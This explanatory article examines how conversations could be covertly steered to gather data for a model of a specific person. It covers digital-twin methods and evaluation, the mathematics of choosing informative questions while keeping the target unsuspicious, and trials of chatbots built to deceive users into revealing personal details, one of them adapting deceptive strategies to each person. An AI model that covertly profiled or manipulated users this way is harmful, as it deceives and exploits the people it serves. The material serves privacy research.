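# Steering conversations to gather the data for a model of a specific person

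## What it means to model a person from conversation

A model of a person uses data about one individual to predict what that individual would say, choose or write. Researchers usually build one by giving the person's data to a large language model (a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it) and instructing it to answer as that person. They call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions the way the person would, and adds that every twin loses something because no set of inputs captures a whole human being.

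Researchers who build digital twins mostly get their data by recruiting participants and giving them a long interview or survey. Someone could also get such data by talking with a person, the target, who does not know the conversation's purpose. They would have to steer the conversation, which means choosing topics, questions and replies that draw out the data needed for the model.

Suppose a finance manager starts using a free chatbot that a stranger runs. The chatbot does help her with budgeting. Over a few weeks it also keeps steering the conversation back to how she judges suppliers and what makes her hesitate over a payment, and it stores every message. The stranger then gives the transcript to a language model. He can ask the model whether she would approve a certain payment to a new supplier, have it write to one of her colleagues in her style, or try a dozen versions of a request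 on it before he sends one to her.

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, separate two powers that this example mixes. Predicting the approval and rehearsing the request both *simulate* the manager, and she may never see any output. The message to her colleague *acts* as her, and somebody else bears part of the risk. They call a model that someone builds without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin", and they argue that a main reason to build one is to influence the person more effectively. (Theirs is a conceptual paper. The cases in it are hypothetical, like the finance manager.)

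### Voice, preferences and decisions

The stranger wants three different things from the manager, and they call for different data.

The target's voice is both a sound and a manner of writing. Voice cloning, which generates new speech that sounds like a particular person, needs a recording, so even weeks of typed chat don't help reproduce the sound of her voice for a fake phone call. Any sample of her writing helps reproduce her written style: vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation and tone. However, people may well write differently to a chatbot than to a longtime colleague. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital twins, scores this manner of expression separately from the mindset behind it, since a twin can get one right and the other wrong. People who know the target also use more than style to recognize her. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), 30 people played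 a game in which they tried to spot which of two chat partners was really their acquaintance. They relied on personality traits and biographical facts as well as writing style.

Preferences are what the manager likes, values and believes. She can state them, so conversation is a natural source.

Decision patterns are what the manager does when the choice is real, and conversation may be a poor guide to them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and built a twin of each person. Adding the interviews and surveys to basic demographic facts improved predictions of attitudes and personality traits, but not of choices in economic games played for real money. The average error for those choices was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and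 survey data, compared with 0.21 when participants' own repeat choices served as the prediction. These were life-story interviews, whereas a steered chat could ask directly about past invoice approvals, though whether that would help is an open question. A transcript of the manager's opinions on payment controls might predict her answers to a survey on the subject much better than it predicts which invoices she approves.

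### Elicitation and its neighbours

The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as collecting information that is not readily available "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". The person who supplies the information does not know what it is for. A researcher who interviews a consenting participant gets similar data, but openly.

Passive collection gathers existing data without a conversation. The attacker in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses only public social media posts, images and metadata, and does not need to train a model. Companies can often use richer data that they already hold, such as customer databases and repeat surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey, as a stand-in for such records. They built twins of respondents from its 2023 wave, which has more than 900 question-answer pairs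 per person. A steered conversation is useful to an actor with records like these only if it adds information the records lack.

A third activity, inference, is working out facts that a text implies but its writer never meant to disclose. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. On 520 real Reddit profiles, the tested language models' first guesses were up to 85% accurate on attributes such as location, age and income. Inference works on any text, whether elicited or scraped, but it produces a list of attributes, which is far from a model of how someone decides.

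Memorisation is a separate matter, and most older privacy research is about it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines it as a model's tendency to store and reproduce specific examples from its training data. As Staab and colleagues point out, an attacker who extracts memorised text can only get what went into training, and the finance manager's chats were not in any training data before the stranger collected them. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection against direct leaks of chats. Inference, leaks through AI agents and attacks that combine public information together made up less than 8%. This imbalance is one reason there is less evidence on elicitation than the subject's age would suggest.

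Staab and colleagues also formalized the steered case, and their notation fits the manager example well. The operator gives the chatbot a public task *T<sub>p</sub>* (help with budgets) and a hidden task *T<sub>h</sub>* (learn how the manager approves payments). In each round *i*, the manager sends a message *m<sub>i</sub>*, and the system produces a public response that she reads and a hidden one, visible only to the operator, that records what the system has learned so far. The next public response can build on this hidden record, which distinguishes steering from logging a chat. In their version, the hidden task was to infer personal attributes, and they tested it in simulation. The same structure applies when the hidden task is to learn how she decides rather than where she lives, but that task is harder to do and its success is harder to check.

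### Three ways to give a model someone's data

The simplest way to use the transcript is to put it in the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers. Park and colleagues did this with their interview transcripts, which averaged about 6,500 words. The model does not change, and it imitates a different person when given a different transcript.

With retrieval, the builder keeps the data in a searchable store, and for each new question, software adds only the few pieces that seem most relevant to the prompt. This works for archives too large to paste in whole. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the weakness is the search step. If the search misses the one message in which the manager explained why she once refused a supplier, the model answers as though she had never written it.

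Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's data, adjusting its parameters to fit that person. It needs a lot of data, takes more computing power, and can overfit, meaning the model learns accidents of the sample along with the person's real habits.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 72,652 private messages from one volunteer, spanning ten years. Fine-tuning did better at everyday chat, where style matters most. Retrieval and a related memory system did better on questions about opinions and preferences. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply that matched the volunteer's style, while the retrieval version answered *The Lord of the Rings* in phrasing that sounded less like the volunteer. Combinations of the two approaches did best overall. The study used only one person and one fairly small model,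 so the ranking may not hold generally.

If it does hold, it matters for modeling the stranger, because a few weeks of chat is closer in size to Park's interviews than to a decade of messages. That much chat fits easily in a prompt, and a model given it would probably reproduce the manager's opinions better than her style.

Another kind of fine-tuning does not need much data from the target. Park and colleagues trained a model on *other* participants' interviews, surveys and answers, so that it learned how what people say about themselves relates to the answers they give. They then gave it the data of someone it had not seen. This raised the share of survey questions that the model answered correctly from 69.0% to 75.2%. A company with a million users could do the same, but a fraudster with one target and no comparable data could not.

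### Checking whether the model has captured the person

A twin should be tested on held-out responses, which are real answers or choices that the builder keeps from the twin and then compares with its predictions. Otherwise, the twin could do well just by repeating what the manager already told the chatbot. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) explains that Twin-2K-500, a widely used dataset, has 500 questions for building each twin and 88 held-out questions for scoring it. The test questions must also differ in substance from the questions used to build the twin. Park and colleagues removed survey questions from the test when they overlapped in substance with something the interviewer had asked.

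Say the manager answers 100 held-out questions, and the twin matches her on 70. Is that good? It depends on two other numbers.

- **Test-retest consistency.** Two weeks later she answers the same 100 questions again and repeats her own answer on 80. People change their minds, misread questions and hover between options, so 100 was never a fair target. Dividing the twin's score by hers gives 70/80, or 0.875, and researchers often report this "normalised" accuracy.
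- **Demographics-only baseline.** A second model knows only facts such as her age, sex and income, and it matches her on 60. So most of the twin's 70 has nothing to do with her in particular. The conversation bought 10 questions out of the 20 that separate the baseline from her own consistency.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, Park and colleagues found that predictions from demographics alone were 60.4% accurate and twins built from interviews were 69.4% accurate, while participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. The interviews closed a little under half of the gap between demographics and participants' own consistency, although the normalised score of 0.87 sounds close to complete.

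In the same study, giving every participant the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, about one point less than the demographic model. An attacker who infers only the manager's age, occupation and city from her posts would therefore have very little to go on for questions of this kind. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds, using personality questionnaires, that low average error is not by itself evidence that a model has captured an individual. Most people score somewhere near the middle, so a model can achieve low average error by guessing the middle for everyone.

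Test-retest consistency is a benchmark that a model can in principle beat. If the manager would say yes to some question nine times in ten, two of her own answers agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. Studies also measure accuracy differently. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the General Social Survey, while Kinzinger and Hartmann gave partial credit for near misses, so that a 6 in place of a 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Because of this difference, Kinzinger and Hartmann's best result of 78.8% does not show that their twins did better than Park's.

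### Who might do it, and what would have to be true

A fraudster may need the model to work only once. Li (2026) reported in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* that federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment in November 2026 accusing three men of using AI to pose as executives and lawyers and taking in over $129 million. Criminals have also used AI to profile victims, which Anthropic (2025) listed among the misuses of its Claude models in a threat report. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarised the case, in which a user of a Russian-speaking forum had Claude turn people's browsing records into ranked interests and behavioural patterns.

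An intelligence service would have more patience and money. According to documents described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), GoLaxy, a Chinese company closely aligned with its government's interests, profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress. Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* has since put the archive online for others to examine. Both profiling cases were passive collection, using stolen or harvested data, so neither is evidence that anyone drew the data out through conversation.

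Companies and employers have the easiest access to the data, since people already talk to companies' products and work on employers' systems. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine an employer simulating a worker to predict whether they will burn out or take an interest in a union.

The remaining candidate is an AI system that steers conversations without an outside attacker behind it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of people's conversations with chatbots, classed 18.3% of turns as successful steering by the system and another 24.6% as failed attempts. Participants disclosed personal data more often in conversations where steering succeeded. This is a correlation, and people may follow a chatbot's lead more readily in conversations where they would have opened up anyway. The finding also does not show that any system was trying to build a model of anyone.

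Whoever the actor is, the finance manager's story needs four things to be true:

1. **People reveal the data.** The manager has to tell the chatbot things that bear on her voice, preferences or decisions, and steering has to get more out of her than an ordinary chat would.
2. **The data improve the model.** The twin has to beat the demographics-only baseline. For an actor who already holds her emails or purchase history, it also has to beat a twin built from those.
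3. **The model is useful against the target.** Matching her survey answers is not the same as moving her. The rehearsed request has to work better than one that a competent stranger could write without any model.
4. **The target does not notice.** She might fail to notice that she is talking to an AI, that it is collecting data, or that somebody is building a model of her. These are different failures, and telling her about one does not tell her about the others.

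No published experiment seems to have tested all four links on the same people, so the evidence comes from separate studies. Their results are hard to combine because the links are probably not independent. If they were independent and each held for 70% of targets, the whole chain would hold for about 24% of them. But more pointed questions should give the model better data and also make the manager more suspicious, while someone who trusts the chatbot completely may both reveal more and notice less.

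## The mathematics of choosing what to ask

The stranger's chatbot can't ask the finance manager everything, because each message uses up some of her time and patience. It has to choose its questions, much as statisticians who can run only a few experiments have to choose between them. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much uncertainty its result should remove on average. A question to a person can be valued the same way, by treating the question as an experiment and the answer as its result.

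### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an unknown can take several values with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, because a bet on heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none.

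The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy left afterwards. Write θ for whatever the questioner wants to know, *x* for the question and *y* for the answer:

EIG(*x*) = *H*(θ) − E<sub>*y*</sub>[*H*(θ | *x*, *y*)]

Here E<sub>*y*</sub> is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose the manager is equally likely to be cautious or bold, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Bold people answer yes to a question 80% of the time, and cautious people 20% of the time. After a yes, the stranger should assign probability 0.8 to bold, and after a no, 0.8 to cautious. Either way 0.722 bits remain, so the question has an EIG of 0.278 bits. If the two types instead answer yes 60% and 40% of the time, 0.971 bits remain and the EIG is only 0.029 bits. The gap between the types is three times as wide for the 80/20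 question, but its EIG is almost ten times as large.

The same quantity has a second form:

EIG(*x*) = *H*(*y* | *x*) − E<sub>θ</sub>[*H*(*y* | θ, *x*)]

A question's expected information gain (EIG) is how unpredictable its answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be to someone who already knew θ. The subtraction matters because the question with the least predictable answer may reveal nothing about θ. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The answer is hard to guess, but it would be just as hard to guess for someone who knew the person's taste in films perfectly, so the EIG is zero.

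### Knowing the type is not knowing the decision

The stranger wants to know whether the manager will approve a particular payment, and her boldness matters only because it helps him predict that. If bold managers approve such payments 70% of the time and cautious ones 30%, his best estimate before any question is 50%. After a bold answer to the 80/20 question, it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. That lowers the entropy of the decision from 1 bit to 0.958, so the question provides 0.278 bits about her type but only 0.042 bits about what she will do.

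More questions about her type can help him only so much. Even if he learned it with certainty, he would gain 0.119 bits of information about the decision and predict it correctly only 70% of the time.

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) therefore scores a question by the predictions it improves. Let *z* be a decision drawn from the list of decisions that the questioner wants to predict, and *d* the target's choice in it:

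EPIG(*x*) = E<sub>*z*,*y*</sub>[*H*(*d* | *z*) − *H*(*d* | *z*, *x*, *y*)]

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) used this name for a quantity that David MacKay had introduced in 1992 as "Mean Marginal Information Gain".

EPIG can reverse the ranking of two questions. Suppose the 60/40 question is about something close to the payment itself, so that 75% of the managers who would approve the payment answer yes, as do 25% of those who would refuse. With the approval rates above, 60% of bold managers and 40% of cautious ones still answer yes. A questioner who considers only the manager's type would reject this question, although it is the best one available.

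| Question | Bits about her type | Bits about her decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20, depends only on type | 0.278 | 0.042 |
| 60/40, depends only on type | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| 60/40, depends on the decision | 0.029 | 0.189 |

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Its example is a model that has to predict a curve between 0 and 1. Measurements far outside that interval can provide unlimited information about the curve as a whole, while the information they provide about the interval approaches zero. In the paper's experiments, a program chose its own training examples. When it chose them by how much they revealed about the model's parameters, its predictions got worse as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure examples and the program tended to choose them.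 A conversation can cover almost any topic, so this problem should be severe for a chatbot that tries to learn everything about a person.

### Systems that choose their own questions

Researchers have built such questioners for legitimate personalisation, with users who know that the system is trying to learn their preferences.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), an early method that chose questions without explicit calculation. The researchers simply prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept, then predicted their answers to new cases. The study had 388 participants across all its methods. In 6 of 10 settings,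 or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed, GATE's predictions beat those based on a paragraph that users wrote about their own preferences. The researchers found no sign that the questioning had changed what people preferred.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues also skipped the calculation. They took complete profiles of people's film tastes, deleted one piece at a time, and trained a model to ask for the missing piece, asking about general tastes before specific ones.

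Calculating EIG seems to help, at least with models from a couple of years ago. Choudhury and colleagues had language models play 20 Questions, with another model giving the answers. GPT-4o identified the target animal 45% of the time when it simply asked the question that seemed best. It reached 93% when software listed possible animals, discarded those that contradicted earlier answers, and picked the question with the highest estimated EIG. Without the discarding step, success fell to 25%, because the model kept proposing animals that earlier answers had ruled out. The advantage was much smaller in a second test, on the film preferences of 200 simulated users. Tastes are vaguer than animals, and the same taste can produce different answers.

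*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) uses EPIG to choose survey questions. It summarises a person's answers as 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each number is. The system has learned from earlier respondents how these numbers relate to answers, so it can work out which unasked question would most improve its predictions on the questions of interest. It updates the numbers after each reply and chooses again. It stops when the best remaining question's score falls below a set fraction of the best score at the start of that person's survey, so someone whose early answers settle most of the uncertainty gets fewer questions.

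Xu and colleagues tested this by feeding VISTA the recorded answers of 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions, with 93.5% of the accuracy gain from a respondent's full history. The first two questions alone gave 70.1%. Computerised adaptive testing, the standard method for adaptive questionnaires, places each person on a single trait and stops once it has measured that trait precisely enough. In this test, it stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2% of the gain, or 42.2% with the most favourable threshold, although the paper's appendix gives a maximum of 34.8%. This fits the point about types and decisions, though VISTA also modelled much more about each person than a single trait.

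The 93.5% is a share of a small gain. In a separate test with full histories, a language model got 64.9% of held-out answers right when steered by a respondent's 32 numbers and 63.3% when steered toward the average respondent. The statistical model that infers the numbers did better without the language model, at 78.9% against 72.7%, so anyone who wanted only predictions could leave the language model out. VISTA also did worse on PrimeX, a smaller survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, where it asked a quarter of the available questions and kept 62.5% of the gain, about level with adaptive testing.

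Like the model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants, VISTA needs other people's data. It was trained on data from 3,956 respondents who had answered the same survey.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) ties its questions more closely to a decision. It describes a system that questions an investor and recommends one of 75 portfolios. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much the investor cares about risk, fees, income and other factors. Each guess implies a ranking of the portfolios, and the system asks the question with the largest expected reduction in the entropy of that ranking. Telling apart two guesses that rank the portfolios identically doesn't reduce this entropy, even if they disagree about the investor.

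The researchers measured regret, or how much worse the recommended portfolio is for the investor than the best one in the catalogue, averaged over five simulated investors with 50 runs each. GUIDE's regret fell from 0.278 after one turn to 0.038 after five, when two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL, were at 0.560 and 0.461. It then rose to 0.081 by turn 15, while a version of GUIDE that asked only for choices between two options stayed near 0.027. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of other kinds were predicted to be informative but disturbed estimates that were already good. On this explanation, the system's forecast of what it would learn was wrong, and one purpose of a stopping rule is to protect against such errors.

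GUIDE also starts with knowledge from a national survey of investors, but that knowledge made no visible difference by itself: first-turn regret was 0.442 without it and 0.444 with it. Regret dropped to 0.279 once the system also spent its first turns finding out which considerations mattered to the investor. (No version had that opening phase without the survey knowledge, so the two may work together.)

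GATE is the only one of these systems whose researchers had it question real people. The next section covers randomised trials, including Zhang and colleagues' trial of adaptive elicitation.

### When the target doesn't know

Li and colleagues treated elicitation as a trade-off between accuracy and the user's time and effort. A covert questioner faces other costs. A question can make the target suspicious, she can give false answers, and she decides when the conversation ends. One way to write the problem is:

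maximise over π: E[*H*(*d*) − *H*(*d* | *h<sub>T</sub>*)]

subject to: P(she becomes suspicious by turn *T*) ≤ δ

The policy π chooses each message in light of the conversation so far, *h*. *T* is the turn at which she leaves, and *h<sub>T</sub>* is the record the questioner has by then. The limit δ is the risk of discovery that the questioner will accept. Solving this takes three functions that the openly run systems can mostly ignore:

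- ***s*(*x*, *h*)** is the chance that message *x*, coming after conversation *h*, makes her suspicious.
- ***r*(*a* | *y*, *x*, *h*)** is the chance that she replies *a* when the true answer is *y*.
- ***q*(*x*, *h*)** is the chance that she leaves after message *x*.

No published study seems to have measured *s* in people, so we can't yet say how many useful questions a given δ allows. Estimates of *r* and *q* from ordinary surveys can't be assumed to apply, because survey respondents know that somebody is collecting their answers. *Say Something Else* (2026) uses a related measure, in which a language model rates how obviously a person is holding something back, but this concerns whether the questioner notices evasion rather than whether the target notices questioning.

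The functions also depend on each other. A suspicious manager might leave, or she might stay and answer carelessly or falsely, which would damage the record without the stranger knowing. The pointed questions that risk making her suspicious are probably also the most informative. In the table above, one question close to the payment gives 0.189 bits, while any number of harmless questions about her type can give no more than 0.119 bits in total.

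Engineers have solved a cleaner version of this problem. In *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, Lo and Bloch (2026) study a party, Alice, who wants to detect a change in a communication channel as soon as possible. She can probe the channel, but an observer, Eve, watches for probing. Lo and Bloch limit the relative entropy *D*, which measures how different Eve's observations are when Alice probes and when she doesn't. With *D* in natural units rather than bits, Eve's rates of false alarms and missed detections must add up to at least 1 − √(*D*/2). If *D* is below 0.02, the sum is at least 0.9, compared with 1 for blind guessing.

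Under such a limit, probing helps Alice only a little. The more certainty she demands before declaring a change, the longer she waits, and the time probing saves grows only with the square root of that wait. If the wait becomes 100 times longer, the saving becomes about 10 times larger, so it is a smaller share of the wait.

The same may not hold for conversations, which differ from the model in ways that mostly favour the questioner. Lo and Bloch assume that Alice learns nothing unless she probes. In a chat, the manager reveals a good deal just by using the budgeting tool, and a chatbot that only listens asks no questions that could make her suspicious. They also assume that Eve knows exactly how Alice would probe, whereas the manager doesn't know what a steered conversation would look like. One difference favours the manager. Eve only watches the channel, but the manager also supplies the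 data, so she can spoil it once she suspects something.

### Stable preferences, honest answers and a known list

All of this mathematics assumes that the person's preferences are stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that surveys of moral preferences usually ask each person only once, which makes sense only if the person would give the same answers later.

For the "cautious or bold" example, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, from 579,114 respondents. The estimated reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things, and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choices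 between lotteries. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a correlation of 0.8 between two sittings as evidence that a measure is reliable.

Different measures of risk appetite also agreed poorly with one another, so boldness may not be a single trait. The manager could rate herself as a risk-taker, drive carefully, and approve payments according to some habit unrelated to either. Then the stranger has chosen the wrong θ, and learning it more precisely would not help him much. This problem affects EPIG less, because it scores a question only by how much it helps predict her decision, but EPIG can't remove the part of that decision that would change if she made it again next week.

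The reliability of frequency measures ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. A questioner would presumably do better asking about regular habits than about broad character traits.

Even uncommon false answers greatly reduce a question's value. Suppose the manager gives the opposite of her true answer to the 80/20 question one time in five, whatever her type. Bold managers now answer yes 68% of the time and cautious ones 32%. The question's value falls from 0.278 bits to 0.096 for her type, and from 0.042 to 0.015 for her decision. These figures assume that the questioner knows the rate of false answers and allows for it. A questioner who assumes that every answer is true also becomes overconfident. After two bold answers to separate questions of this kind, he would be 94% sure that she is bold, when he should be 82% sure.

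People can mislead a questioner without meaning to. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu. In that part of the study, the model's predictions were slightly worse when it had people's written descriptions of their preferences than when it had no information about them, though the difference may have been noise.

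EPIG also needs a list of the decisions to predict and some idea of how often each will come up. VISTA had a list because its targets were other questions from the same survey. Xu and colleagues name the gap between surveys and behaviour among their limitations, and cite older research finding that attitudes predict behaviour best when both are equally specific. Someone who wants a general-purpose twin of the manager has no list of decisions. Bickford Smith and colleagues fall back on using the pool of available questions as the list, which for a chatbot would mean optimising for whatever people happen to chat about. The fraudster has an easier task because he knows exactly which decision he wants to predict.

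## Randomised trials of chatbots built to draw out personal information

People questioned by GATE knew that its purpose was to learn their preferences. Researchers have also tested chatbots designed to collect personal information, and told participants about that goal only afterwards. These trials bear on the first step in the finance manager's story, that steering gets more information out of her than an ordinary chat would. One also provides some evidence on how often people give a covert questioner false answers, which the questioner's optimisation problem left open. The models' built-in refusals did not prevent any of the studies.

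### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built twelve chatbots by combining three open models with four sets of instructions. The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The instructions differed as follows:

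- **Benign:** the chatbot simply converses, with no instruction to collect anything.
- **Direct:** it openly asks for personal information throughout the chat.
- **User-benefit:** it helps with the person's request first and then asks.
- **Reciprocal:** it helps and asks too, but adds empathy, emotional support and a sense of mutual sharing.

The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each person to one chatbot. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of talking to the chatbot. They chatted about anything they liked, then filled in a questionnaire. The study took about 20 minutes, and participants received $4. At the end, the researchers explained its real purpose and let people withdraw their data. Of the 600 people who finished, 502 remained after the researchers removed those who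 had failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or given the same answer to every question.

A language model trained to extract structured data from text then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories ranging from names to credit card numbers. One researcher coded 60 conversations by hand, and agreement with the model was 0.818 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing chatbots, though the exact counts are less reliable.

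The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most details, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots collected significantly fewer, and the benign ones almost none. The paper's abstract calls the reciprocal chatbots' social strategy the most effective, but that judgement is also based on how risky the chatbots seemed to people.

| Chatbot | Details collected | Trust, compared with benign | Share of the 40 people caught giving false details |
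|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Most | Lower | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most | Lower | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer | No significant difference | 4 |
| Benign | Almost none | – | 3 |

The gap between the benign chatbots and the rest mostly shows that people answer personal questions when a chatbot asks them. In 84.9% of conversations, the benign chatbots rarely asked any. A fairer test of the two strategies is to compare them with the direct chatbots, which asked without any particular strategy, and by volume neither strategy did better. (The user-benefit comparison is blurred, because the direct chatbots often helped people before asking anyway, without any instruction to do so.)

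All three kinds of malicious chatbot asked for personal data about equally often, so the frequency of requests doesn't explain why the reciprocal ones collected less. The chatbots may have asked different questions, and people may have been more willing to give full answers to some kinds than to others.

People liked the reciprocal chatbots much better. They rated their questions about as relevant and justified as those of the benign chatbots, and nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with them. People reported discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% of those with user-benefit ones. One person who wanted career advice from a user-benefit chatbot complained that it had asked for a name and age when it should have asked about skills. A few people found the reciprocal chatbots' human touches fake, especially the stories about other people's experiences.

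### How many of the answers were true

Participants who had talked to direct or user-benefit chatbots were significantly more likely to say afterwards that they had given the chatbot false information. Those who had talked to reciprocal chatbots were about as unlikely to say this as those who had talked to benign ones.

To test these admissions, Zhan and colleagues compared what people had told the chatbot with Prolific's records of their age, gender, country and other demographic details. They sampled 70 people who admitted giving false information and 70 who said they had not. Many conversations contained nothing that could be checked. Among the people whose details could be checked, 40 of the 41 who had admitted lying had given false details, and 17 of the 20 who had claimed to be truthful had given details that matched.

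So the self-reports were right in 57 of 61 cases, or 93%. This doesn't mean that 93% of the answers were true. The researchers chose equal numbers of admitted liars and self-declared truth-tellers, so their sample can't show what share of the answers given to any chatbot were false. The table's last column would also make the benign chatbots look good even if their users were no more honest, because people who tell a chatbot very little give the researchers little to check. The figure of 17 out of 20 comes from a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

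Still, the self-reports and the checks agree on the direction of the difference, which matters to anyone modelling a person. If the manager answers falsely one time in five, her answers to three separate 80/20 questions give a chatbot less information about her type than one truthful answer would (0.253 bits against 0.278).

False answers also do more harm to a model of one person than to a survey, where some errors cancel out across respondents. If the manager tells a false story about a supplier, it can become part of the evidence for every prediction the model makes about suppliers.

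However, some lies would do less damage to a model of a person than others. Several participants gave the direct and user-benefit chatbots an obvious pseudonym, and some gave an age range or a continent instead of an age or a country. Someone who does that can still describe a real problem at work in their own words. The pseudonym would hinder a fraudster who needs to know whom he is talking to, but it would hardly affect the predictions of a model of that person. Zhan and colleagues could check only demographic facts, so nobody knows how truthful people were about their opinions, habits and past decisions, which are more important for such a model.

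Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Most of these details are used in a demographics-only baseline, which barely beat guessing the most common answer in Park and colleagues' study. The direct chatbots may therefore have collected the most details largely by gathering facts that reveal little about an individual.

### Compared with a web form

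Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people and asked them for personal details in a short optional form, promising a more personalised chatbot in return. Only 12 people (24%) filled in any of it. Four of the 12 gave false information, including all three who completed every field.

The researchers compared this with the two groups whose chatbots had collected the most personal information. Both chatbots used the larger Llama model. In the user-benefit group, 39 of 40 people disclosed something personal, as did 40 of 43 in the reciprocal group.

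This comparison favours the chatbots. The researchers picked their two best-performing chatbots and recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The form also had a button for skipping it, whereas a person talking to a chatbot has to ignore or deflect each question. The paper compares the 6% of people who completed every field of the form with the 84% and 88% of questions answered in the two chatbot groups. The first figure is a share of people and the other two are shares of questions, so someone who left a single field blank would not count towards the 6%.

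The difference in depth is more convincing, and more relevant to modelling. The form had an open question about anything else that might help with personalisation. It drew three replies, each a single sentence about liking something, such as country music. In the two chatbot groups, more than 90% of people gave information beyond the form's fixed fields, and many talked about their families, living situations or health. One person who asked for honeymoon advice described how the relationship began, and said that their mother opposed the marriage but that they knew what was best for their own life.

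A program that counts details might score that story as a handful of items, and the trial had no way to measure how useful it would be for modelling the person. The story could be more useful than a completed form because it records how they handled a real decision under pressure from someone close to them.

### Choosing a strategy for each person

The chatbots in that trial followed the same instructions with everyone, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, built one that adapts to the conversation. A language model reads the conversation so far and estimates how willing the person is to disclose information and how precise their answers are. Software then picks one of four kinds of strategy: gradual changes of subject, statements that invite correction, social influence, or deception. A language model then rewrites the reply to make the strategy less obvious.

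The researchers tested this in November 2024 on 84 people in China, mostly university students with technical backgrounds. Each person had nine conversations about study, work and everyday life. In half of the comparisons the chatbot sought a particular category of information, such as finances or health, and in the rest it sought personal information of any kind. Besides the adaptive chatbot, the researchers tested four that each used a single strategy, one that chose among the four strategies at random, and a baseline.

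That baseline chatbot had the same hidden goal and rewriting step, and lacked only the four strategies. Even without them, it obtained some personal information in 54.8% of conversations when pursuing a particular category. The trial therefore measures what the strategies add to a chatbot that is already trying to collect information covertly, not to an ordinary one.

In the headline result, strategies raised the success rate by 205.4%. Averaged over all the versions with strategies, 61.7% of conversations produced at least one item of the category sought, compared with 20.2% for the baseline. The adaptive chatbot did best, at 73.3%. But the paper compares that figure with a baseline of 32.7%, an increase of 124.2%, and doesn't explain why the baseline has two values. The six versions' separate success rates average 57.1%, which would be an increase of about 75% over the 32.7% baseline, so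 the size of the headline effect depends heavily on which baseline is right.

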